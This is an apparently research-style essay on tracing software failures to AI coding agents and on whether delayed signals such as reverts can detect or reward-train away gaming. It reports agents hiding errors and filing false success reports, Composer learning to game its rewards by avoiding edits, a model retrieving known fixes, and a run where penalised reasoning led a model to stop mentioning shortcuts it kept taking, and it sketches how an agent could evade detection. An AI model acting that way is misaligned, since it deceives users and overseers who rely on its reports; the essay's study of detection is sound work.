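When one of these measures shows a failure, a team needs to find out which change caused it, who wrote that change, which agent and model version were used, and whether the agent gamed the task or made an honest mistake. A wrong answer to any of these makes the later answers unreliable. Repository history often shows the faulty change and sometimes its author, but it almost never shows whether the author was gaming the task.

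### Finding the faulty change

Outside projects such as the Linux kernel, a commit that repairs a bug rarely names the commit that introduced it. Researchers usually fill the gap with SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed in 2005. As Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) explain, it finds the last change to each line that a bug fix altered, and treats those changes as the likely cause. It works like this:

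1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, usually from a word such as "fix" in its message or a link to a bug report.
2. List the existing lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. For each of those lines, run Git's "blame" command on the version just before the fix. The command shows which commit last changed the line.
4. Label those commits as bug-inducing, after dropping any that can't be responsible, such as commits that a developer made after the customer had reported the bug.

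Suppose the agent's March change to the web shop's export added two lines, one that catches any error and one that returns an empty file. In June, the maintainer's fix deletes both lines and instead writes a blank cell when an address is missing. Git shows that the agent's commit last changed the deleted lines, so SZZ correctly labels that commit as the source of the bug. Small differences in the history would change this result.

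| What else happens | Commit that SZZ labels as bug-inducing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent's March commit |
| In April, a colleague moves the two lines to another file | The colleague's commit, unless the tool follows moved lines |
| In April, a colleague renames a variable in both lines | The colleague's commit |
| The June fix also rewords a column heading from January | The agent's commit and the January commit |
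| The June fix keeps the two lines and only adds a check in front of them | None |
| The June fix changes a different file, which prepares orders for export | Whichever commit last changed the lines in that file |

*Beyond Blame* (2026) found that the blame command alone could not identify the faulty commit in more than 40% of cases. In 28%, finding it meant searching further back in the history, and in 13% the faulty commit and the fix had no file in common. Fixes that only added lines made up 17%. The paper's tool, which lets a language model search the project's history, reached an F1 score of only 0.48 to 0.74 on 2,102 known pairs of bugs and fixes. F1 combines the share of flagged commits that are actually faulty with the share of faulty commits found, and 1 is perfect. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method based on a language model found only 55.2%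 of the faulty commits in the Linux kernel.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites earlier research on other sources of error in SZZ. A sizeable share of the lines that SZZ flags come from refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Switching to a different algorithm for comparing two versions of a file changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. A third of bug reports are misclassified, so some "fixes" don't repair bugs. Some variants of SZZ skip comments and simple renames, but they can't separate the edits that belong to the repair from the other edits in a mixed commit.

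If these errors are random with respect to who wrote the commit, they make the bug rates of agents and humans look closer than they are. Suppose agents write 20% of a project's commits but introduce 40% of its bugs, so that an agent commit is 2.7 times as likely as a human one to introduce a bug. If SZZ identifies the right commit 60% of the time and otherwise picks one at random, it will attribute 32% of the bugs to agents, and an agent commit will appear only 1.9 times as likely as a human one to introduce a bug.

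If an agent games a bug fix by adding a useless check and leaving the faulty line alone, the eventual repair will probably change that line. SZZ then labels the commit that introduced the bug and misses the agent's fake fix.

### What SZZ studies have found about agents

*Is AI-Written Code Buggier Than Human Code?*, a 2026 blog post, traced bug fixes through 112,382 commits in 28 public repositories and found that agent commits were no more likely than human ones to introduce bugs. It is the largest comparison that names its agent tiers separately.

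The analysis compared commits within the same repository and adjusted for lines added, lines deleted and files touched. Size was the strongest predictor of whether a commit introduced a bug, so without the adjustment the comparison would mostly have measured who wrote larger changes. For agents that a developer steers, such as Claude Code and Codex, the odds of introducing a bug were 0.57 times those for human commits (interval 0.42 to 0.76). For more autonomous agents, such as Devin and Copilot's coding agent, the odds ratio was 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95).

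The simple form of SZZ used in the post favors agents, as the post explains, because it never labels a bug fix as bug-inducing and agents write more than their share of fixes. This bias could be considerable. In data from Khosravani and Mockus, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits were bug fixes by a keyword count, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. If 10% of commits introduced a bug, whether or not they were fixes and whoever wrote them, and SZZ ignored the fixes, the apparent rates would be 4.5% for Claude Code and 5.8% for humans. The odds ratio would be 0.76 even though the two were equally reliable.

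The post repeated every analysis with a stricter variant to check for this, on the principle that a result which disappears under that variant isn't real. The ratios support the claim that agents are not much worse than humans more strongly than the claim that they are better. The exclusion also matters for gaming, because the simple method will never label a fake fix that has "fix" in its title.

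Khosravani and Mockus used a coarser method. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether an agent had written the previous commit to the same file. Agents had written it less often than their share of each project's commits would predict, with observed-to-expected ratios of 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

The coarse method and ordinary SZZ agreed on whether an agent was responsible in 99% of 357 pairs of fixes and files. But agents were rarely responsible under either method (about seven cases by the coarse method and four by ordinary SZZ), so the two could still disagree on nearly half of the cases that involved agents.

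A larger weakness is that the ratio counts only fixes by humans. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents made most of the early fixes to their own changes. Suppose agents write 20% of the commits and introduce 20% of the bugs, but humans repair only 30% of the agents' bugs and 95% of their own. The ratio would be 0.37, even though agent and human commits were equally likely to introduce a bug.

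*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones, all from popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

These three results conflict with those of Xia and Miller and of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who found that agent-written code needed more repairs than human code. Part of the conflict may arise because the studies control for different things. If agents write larger changes, each change has more chances to contain a bug, and an analysis that adjusts for size removes that effect. The biases above could explain some of the rest. The SZZ results are evidence that agents don't introduce several times as many bugs as people, but they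 don't show whether agents introduce somewhat fewer or somewhat more.

### Finding out who wrote the change

Git records a name and an email address for each commit. When an agent works on a developer's computer, these are often the developer's own, so researchers look for other traces of the agent.

| Trace | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Devin opens pull requests from its own account | Many agents work under a developer's account |
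| Branch name | Codex's branches start with "codex/" | Developers can add their own commits to the branch |
| Co-author line | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in a commit message | Developers can remove it, and it doesn't show who wrote which lines |
| Author-name suffix | Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name | Few agents leave one |
| Configuration file | A project contains a file named CLAUDE.md | It shows that a project has set up an agent, not which changes the agent wrote |

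No single trace is enough to identify agents' changes. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code, but a search for its bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. In Greptile's data, Gupta found that fewer than 1% of pull requests listed a bot as their author.

Merging can also erase an agent's label, because many teams squash a pull request's commits into one. Codex therefore had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 identifiable commits in the data that Khosravani and Mockus searched. A study that looked only at commits would count nearly all of Codex's work as human, but looking only at pull requests would miss 79% of the repositories where Claude Code's commits appear.

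Public counts of agent activity have the same limits. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* treats all its counts as minimums and warns that large estimates based on agents' own labels can vary by 30% to 40% from one run to the next.

The style of a pull request can reveal which agent submitted it. According to *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* (2026), Ghaleb trained a classifier on 41 features of 33,580 pull requests, including commit messages and structure, and it identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. However, all of those pull requests came from five known agents, including Codex and Devin, so the score doesn't measure how well the classifier would find agent-written code among changes that look human.

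Model versions are harder to identify, and they matter because rates of gaming differ so much between models. Bot accounts and branch names don't show the model version, but Claude Code's co-author line can include the model's name, such as "Claude Opus 4.6". *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) checked 200 pull requests and found that the model named in the description matched the one named in the commits 96% to 99% of the time.

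Newer tools record authorship while the agent works instead of inferring it later. Mesa says its commercial tool captures each edit as an agent makes it and attaches the record to the Git commit, with breakdowns by tool and model. The open-source tool agentdiff also digitally signs each record, which should make later tampering detectable. Both tools work only if developers install them beforehand, and neither can label code already in a project.

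### When the label is wrong

Even a clear label on a pull request doesn't prove that the agent wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues tested this on 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. A researcher read the commits and judged who had made the substantive code changes, ignoring trivial edits such as whitespace. A second person independently labelled 100 of the pull requests, and the two agreed closely, with a score of 0.85.

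| Who made the substantive changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 218 | 67.1% |
| Both the agent and a human | 71 | 21.8% |
| Only a human | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

The agent contributed to 88.9% of the audited pull requests, but in about a quarter of those a human had also made real changes. If one of these pull requests fails, the label doesn't show whose changes caused the failure. Labels were more reliable for Devin than for agents that developers supervise. Among the audited pull requests that were also in the survival study, Devin had contributed to 98.4% of the 64 labeled as its work, and the supervised assistants had contributed to 82.8% of the 157 labeled as theirs.

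The human comparison group has no equivalent audit, and it probably contains a good deal of AI-written code. Completion tools that suggest code in a developer's editor leave no explicit trace, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues classify a pull request as human if its author isn't a bot and it has none of the agents' known markers. That rule is reasonable, but it also classifies a pull request as human if a developer pasted in an agent's code or deleted the agent's co-author line.

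Mixing the groups shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose 4% of agent changes and 2% of human changes later fail. If agents wrote 30% of the changes labeled "human", the human failure rate would appear as 2.6%. If humans wrote 6% of the changes labeled "agent", as the audit suggests, the agent rate would appear as 3.9%. Agent changes would then look about 1.5 times as likely to fail, when they are actually twice as likely. A finding of "no difference" could be partly due to agent-written code in both groups.

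Company studies face the same difficulty. According to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human ones, but acknowledged that it was hard to verify who had written each pull request. The figure counts issues flagged by CodeRabbit's reviewer rather than failures after release.

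### Separating the agent from the task, project and reviewer

Even if every change involving an agent were labelled correctly, the labels would not show that the agent's involvement caused a failure. People choose which tasks to give an agent, where to use it and how closely to check its work, and each choice affects the failure rate.

Even a single agent's mix of tasks can differ between its pull requests and the commits it makes directly. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, 45% of Devin's pull requests with a recognised type added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among its direct commits, 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs. A comparison of Devin with humans could therefore depend on whether a researcher collects pull requests or direct commits.

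Differences between projects can be just as misleading. Older research linked 11 programming languages to higher or lower numbers of defects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* recounts that the number of languages fell to four once researchers accounted for mislabelled bug fixes and differences between projects. Agent studies that pool projects have the same weakness.

Careful reviewers lower the later failure rate by stopping faulty changes before the merge, but careful teams also notice and record more of the faults that get through. Many agent changes have no independent reviewer. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users, Hua found that the author had merged 95% of them and that 90% had no approval from anyone else.

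Comparing agents and humans within the same repository controls for differences between projects. The 112,382-commit analysis found its odds ratios below 1 this way, and Rahman and colleagues used the same approach to find that the supervised assistants' code lasts longer. The comparison doesn't control for the choice of task, because a maintainer can give an agent a project's easy issues and keep the hard ones.

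Another approach follows projects before and after they adopt an agent, and compares them with similar projects that don't. This design, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the changes that would have happened anyway:

effect of adoption = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

If the share of changes that need a follow-up fix rises from 2% to 4% among adopters and from 2% to 3% among non-adopters, the estimated effect is one percentage point. The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without adoption.

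*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to Cursor and found a large but temporary increase in development speed, along with a lasting increase in code complexity and static-analysis warnings. The warnings indicate possible problems, not recorded failures, and the results describe whole projects, so they can't link a particular fault to Cursor.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the design. *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026) describes a similar study of 11,097 repositories by Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, which found no significant change in the number of human contributors after projects adopted agents. This result doesn't show whether faults increased or decreased. Adoption studies also have to leave out projects that used an agent from the start, which have no earlier period for comparison. Khosravani and Mockus sampled 28 projects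 that used OpenHands and classified 19 as having used an agent from the start.

### Changing only the model

When an outside event forces developers to change models, the switch can serve as a natural experiment because the developers and projects stay the same. A US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

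Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before access to it was suspended, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua compared the suspension with the average of the periods before and after it, when Fable 5 was available. An ordinary trend over time would be unlikely to rise and fall with access.

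Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3), so it may have had no effect. Hua also studied five ordinary model upgrades, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The merge rate fell by an estimated 0.9 points after an upgrade (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This is weaker evidence than the suspension because developers chose when to upgrade.

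A merge rate measures whether work was completed, and here it had little room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, the people who later used it already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, mostly without anyone else's approval. The rate could have stayed the same whether the model gamed more tasks or fewer.

The same design would be more informative with later outcomes, and Hua includes reverts within 30 days among the secondary outcomes. But reverts are so rare that only a large difference between models would be detectable. The Fable 5 users opened 21,377 pull requests in the two weeks before its release, which would produce only about 50 reverts at Greptile's overall revert rate.

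### Assigning the code at random

Random assignment removes all of these confounders on average. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used it in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Participants first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

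The new participants took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original author had used AI. Any benefit or harm from the original author's AI use was too small or uncertain for the experiment to detect.

That is good evidence against a large effect on maintenance in this setting, but it doesn't cover a coding agent that works alone for an hour. Developers wrote the original code with an AI assistant and could correct its output, and the experiment didn't test for hidden faults that surface months later in a running service. A company could come closer to measuring an agent's effect by randomly assigning comparable issues to agents or people, hiding from reviewers who wrote each change, and tracking every merged change for the same length of time.

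### From a mistake to gaming

A failure may be attributed to the wrong change, author or model, whether or not any work was gamed. Suppose SZZ finds the faulty change 60% of the time, the agent alone wrote 67% of the changes that carry its label, and the model's name is right 97% of the time. If these errors are independent, the full attribution is certain to be right in only about 39% of cases. Counting mixed pull requests as the agent's work raises this to 52%. A developer who investigates a single failure by hand can do much better, but an automated dashboard may not.

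Repository history then runs out. It holds the finished code, the commit message, the name and the time. It doesn't hold the instructions, the commands that the agent ran or the errors that it saw. The two lines that hide the web shop's export error could have at least three explanations:

- The agent never tried an order without an address and added the lines as a general precaution.
- The maintainer told the agent to stop the crashes for now and planned a proper repair later.
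- The agent tried such an order, saw the crash, hid the error and reported that missing addresses now worked.

All three would leave the same code, and only the last is clearly gaming.

Session logs can separate these cases. *SWE-chat*, which Baumann and colleagues collected from more than 700 repositories, contains nearly 18,000 sessions, including the developers' requests, the agents' replies and commands, and the results of those commands. For each linked commit, the logs also record whether the agent or the developer wrote each line. An investigator could start from the faulty lines, find the session that produced them, and check what the developer asked for, whether the agent tested the failing case, and whether the agent's report matched the result.

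A log from the web shop would be strong evidence of gaming if it showed the crash, then the edit that hid it, then a report that the code handled missing addresses. It would still not prove intent, since the agent might have misread the error. Only about 6,600 of the sessions include reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

*SWE-chat* might already be large enough for a first study. In about 13,500 of its sessions (75%), the agent wrote at least some of the code that the developer committed. If 5% of those sessions involved gamed work, there would be around 675 cases, more than three times the 200 gamed changes that the churn comparison would need. Researchers would first have to find those cases, then track the agent's lines through later fixes and reverts.

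About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so the results might not hold for other agents. Developers who expect others to read their logs may also check an agent's work more carefully, which would leave fewer gamed changes to trace.

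## What can the later measures be used for?

A team could use reverts, follow-up fixes and the other later records to detect gaming, to check whether a faster inspection works, or to train agents. They are slow to reveal gaming and risky as a training reward. They are probably most useful for checking the inspection, because they provide evidence that doesn't depend on the inspector's judgement.

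### Waiting for an alarm or inspecting a sample

A team that suspects gaming can have someone examine a random sample of accepted changes each week, without waiting for something to break. The reviewer reads the request and the agent's session log, runs the code on cases the tests don't cover, and checks that any new tests fail on the old code.

Suppose that 5% of merged changes are gamed, as in the earlier examples, and that an inspector recognises 80% of those. Each inspection then has a 4% chance of exposing a gamed change, so the first one would turn up after 25 inspections on average. At half an hour each, that is about 12 hours of work. The chance of finding at least one in n inspections is:

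1 − 0.96^n

It reaches 95% after 74 inspections. A small team that merges 40 agent changes a week could inspect 74 in two weeks, but would wait about 12 weeks on average for the first revert of a gamed change.

A random sample also shows roughly how common gaming is, which a revert rate can't do. Inspectors make mistakes, however. If they also wrongly suspect 2% of the other changes, they will flag 5.9% of the sample, and about a third of those flags will be wrong. A team that knows both error rates can correct for them:

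true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.9 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 5%. The difficulty is finding out the error rates.

Records of reverts, churn and failures take little effort to collect, cover every change, and can reveal faults that an inspector would miss. If 500 of a team's 10,000 merged changes are gamed and the team inspects 200 changes at random, it will examine only about ten of the gamed ones. Later failures can lead it to some of the rest.

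### What maintainers found in code that passed the tests

Human reviewers can reject a lot of work that automated tests accept. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent pull requests for the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The agents had attempted 95 old issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes with tests. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed those tests. METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing ones, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their judgements.

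METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore adjusted each agent's acceptance rate by dividing it by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points lower than the agents' test pass rates.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, but without the projects' automated checks. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The other 31 agent patches had failed the benchmark's tests, and METR used them to check whether the tests were too strict. These patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues.

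The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after a reviewer objects. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be lower for current agents.

The study also doesn't measure gaming. Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor style. Only the first reason closely resembles a gamed completion, and even then the cause could be an honest mistake. An earlier, much smaller study by METR shows how mixed the problems can be. METR staff reviewed 15 pull requests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the original developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had faulty core functionality.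 The reviewers estimated that those four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

Reviewers accepted 68% of the human patches, so a team that inspects a sample of agent changes should mix in human changes and hide who wrote each one. Otherwise it may blame agents for rejections that only reflect how strict its reviewers are.

### Can a faster inspection replace a person?

Reading every change by hand takes a lot of work, so teams will want software to do most of it. One option is the detector of unfaithful reports that Yang and colleagues built. Another is an AI auditor built by the coding-tool company Cursor. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used it on 731 benchmark runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor read each problem and the full session log without seeing whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had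 retrieved the known fix instead of working it out, usually by finding it on the public web.

Cursor then removed the projects' history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, which supports the auditor's finding that retrieval had inflated it. But runs with a retrieved fix accounted for about 55 points of the original score, and the score fell by only 14, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

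A copied fix is usually correct, so it would cause no reverts or complaints in a real project. An auditor can therefore correctly flag an agent for cheating on a benchmark even when the code never fails.

Automated inspectors have faults too. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that evaluated whole programs written from a specification. It often judged code by reading it without running it. Sometimes it repaired bugs before scoring the program, ran the tests already in the repository instead of writing its own, or explained away failures. The Qwen Team measured how often the agent's highest-scored program, out of up to four per task, was also the best according to the original tests. Better instructions raised this from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a more detailed version lowered it to 59.6%. A team can't tell which version of an inspector is better without outside evidence, such as later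 failures.

### A study that would link gaming to later outcomes

The missing study would work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of merged agent changes that have session logs, from many repositories. Starting from known failures would leave out the gamed changes that nobody noticed.
2. Have two reviewers independently label each change as sound, gamed, an honest mistake or unclear, and note the kind of gaming. They see the request, the log and the code at the time of the merge, but nothing that happened afterwards.
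3. Track every later measure for the same period after each merge, for instance 180 days, and check by hand that each failure came from the change in question.
4. Compare gamed changes with other agent changes of similar size in the same repository.
5. Report what share of the gamed changes each measure caught and what share of its alarms were false, separately for each kind of gaming.

If reviewers label changes as they merge and find a fake fix, they ought to tell the project. The project would then repair it, and nobody would learn whether the ordinary records would have exposed it. Researchers can avoid this by giving reviewers changes that merged at least 180 days earlier and hiding all later history from them. The *SWE-chat* logs would suit this approach.

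The following results are invented. They are for a hypothetical sample of 2,000 agent changes, of which 100 are gamed. A false alarm is any alarm about a change that wasn't gamed, even if the change had a real bug.

| Measure | Gamed changes flagged | Other changes flagged | Share of gamed changes caught | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | 4 | 8 | 4% | 67% |
| Mostly rewritten within two weeks | 20 | 190 | 20% | 90% |
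| Verified follow-up fix | 20 | 44 | 20% | 69% |
| Reopened bug | 6 | 19 | 6% | 76% |
| Incident | 2 | 8 | 2% | 80% |
| At least one of these | 35 | 230 | 35% | 87% |

In this example, follow-up fixes are the most useful single measure. They catch as many gamed changes as rewriting does, with less than a quarter of the false alarms. A team that investigated every alarm would read 265 changes, find 35 gamed ones and miss 65.

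Even a study this large would give only approximate answers. With 100 gamed changes, the 95% interval around a catch rate of 20% runs from about 13% to 29%, and the results for each kind of gaming would be less precise. Labelling 2,000 changes twice, at half an hour each time, would take 2,000 hours. Researchers could save time by screening the sample with software, then reading every change it flagged and a random tenth of the others. Each change from that tenth would count ten times in the totals.

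The same data could test a quick inspection. Suppose an automated check had run on all 2,000 changes at the merge and flagged 80 of the gamed changes and 38 of the others, and nobody had acted on its results. If gaming affects the chance of a follow-up fix as in the table, about 17 of the 118 flagged changes would later need one (14%), compared with 47 of the 1,882 unflagged changes (2.5%). If the check had flagged changes at random, about 3.2% of each group would need one.

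This comparison needs only the flags and the later fixes, so a company could make it without labelling the whole sample by hand. The company could also read the logs of the 47 unflagged changes that needed a fix. About four of those changes would be gamed, and their logs would show what the check had missed.

However, the comparison favours checks that find obvious faults. If a check flags mainly suppressed errors, the flagged changes may get no more repairs than the rest, because nobody notices the errors. Before dismissing those flags as false alarms, the team should run the code under the conditions that would trigger the fault.

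### User responses as a training reward

Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt at a task and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewarding code that developers keep is appealing because it matches what they want more closely than rewarding code that passes tests. To game this reward, an agent would have to pass the tests and also fool the people who use the software.

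Companies already train on what users do, though mostly within minutes or hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a tool that suggests a developer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

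0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The gain came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, as intended. The same kind of reward could encourage an agent that is supposed to finish a task to avoid the hard parts.

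*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar case. Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to game the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

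Persistence can mislead as a measure. If an agent attempts only safe edits, a larger share of its edits will last, even though it does less of the work. A team should therefore track how many tasks the agent completes as well as how much of its code survives.

Cursor also measures Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz use it to compare versions of the software that surrounds the model. They don't mention using it as a training reward.

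The Qwen Team trained on developers' replies instead. Its data came from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation by whether the engineer approved of the assistant's work in the next message. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

Training that steered the model towards approved responses and away from rejected ones raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The labels behind these gains were based on how engineers reacted during the conversation, not on whether the code lasted. So an engineer who believes a false report and moves on to the next request produces a neutral or even positive label.

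None of these accounts describes a reward based on whether code survives for weeks or months. One practical obstacle is that the model changes while the company waits. If Cursor released a version every five hours, a reward that arrived after two weeks would be for code written by a model about 67 versions old. Jackson and colleagues write that using an older version's output makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

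### How an agent could learn to avoid detection

An agent can earn a reward for lasting code by writing good code or by writing code whose faults nobody finds. The second could earn more reward, as in the earlier invented example of the web shop's export. Developers there had a 21% chance of tracing a hidden error to the agent's change within 90 days, but a 51% chance of tracing a crash. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a change if no fault has been traced to it after 90 days, and 0 otherwise.

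- Hiding the error earns 0.79 on average.
- A genuine attempt earns 1 if it succeeds. If it fails, the export still crashes and the attempt earns 0.49 on average.

If a genuine attempt succeeds with probability s, it earns s + 0.49 × (1 − s) on average. This exceeds the 0.79 earned by hiding the error only when s is above about 59%. On harder tasks, training would favour hiding the error because that earns more, even if the agent plans no deception.

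An agent could also raise its reward by putting code in a new file that nobody has a reason to edit, or by adding tests that always pass. It could copy a working function instead of changing the original, because other developers are more likely to revise the original. If the reward counted only reverts, the agent could make changes that are hard to remove. These are predictions, since no published experiment seems to have trained an agent on whether its code survives long term.

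Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest gaming became 26% more common. The share of gamed solutions that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

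Penalising the model's written reasoning taught it to stop mentioning shortcuts more than to stop taking them. Penalising reverts might likewise teach an agent to avoid reverts without improving its code, but Google's result doesn't prove this. A model can change its written reasoning without changing its solution, whereas avoiding reverts is harder because the agent has to affect what other people do weeks later.

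### The case for delayed rewards

The best reason to try delayed rewards is that real users are hard to fool. In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people trying to finish their own work are less forgiving. Jackson and colleagues also treat each discovered trick as a bug report on the training system. Cursor changed the rewards after finding the two tricks it describes, but its account can't include any it failed to notice.

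Delayed rewards would also discourage gaming that users complain about, such as stubs in features they use. An agent that learned to avoid such gaming would be better than one that learned only to pass tests, even if it still hid some errors. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

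A company could reduce the risk by combining the delayed reward with checks on how the agent worked. In one of the Qwen Team's experiments, software monitored the agent's commands, network requests and edits during training and penalised suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent passed using such a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so the results leave out any it didn't recognise. The team kept adding patterns to the monitor during training, and argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

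Training on a later measure also makes it less useful as an alarm or a check, because the agent is then rewarded for influencing it. A company should therefore keep at least one measure out of the reward. If it trained an agent to reduce follow-up fixes, for example, it could leave out reopened bugs. If fixes then fell but reopened bugs did not, that would suggest the agent had learned to avoid repairs rather than write better code.
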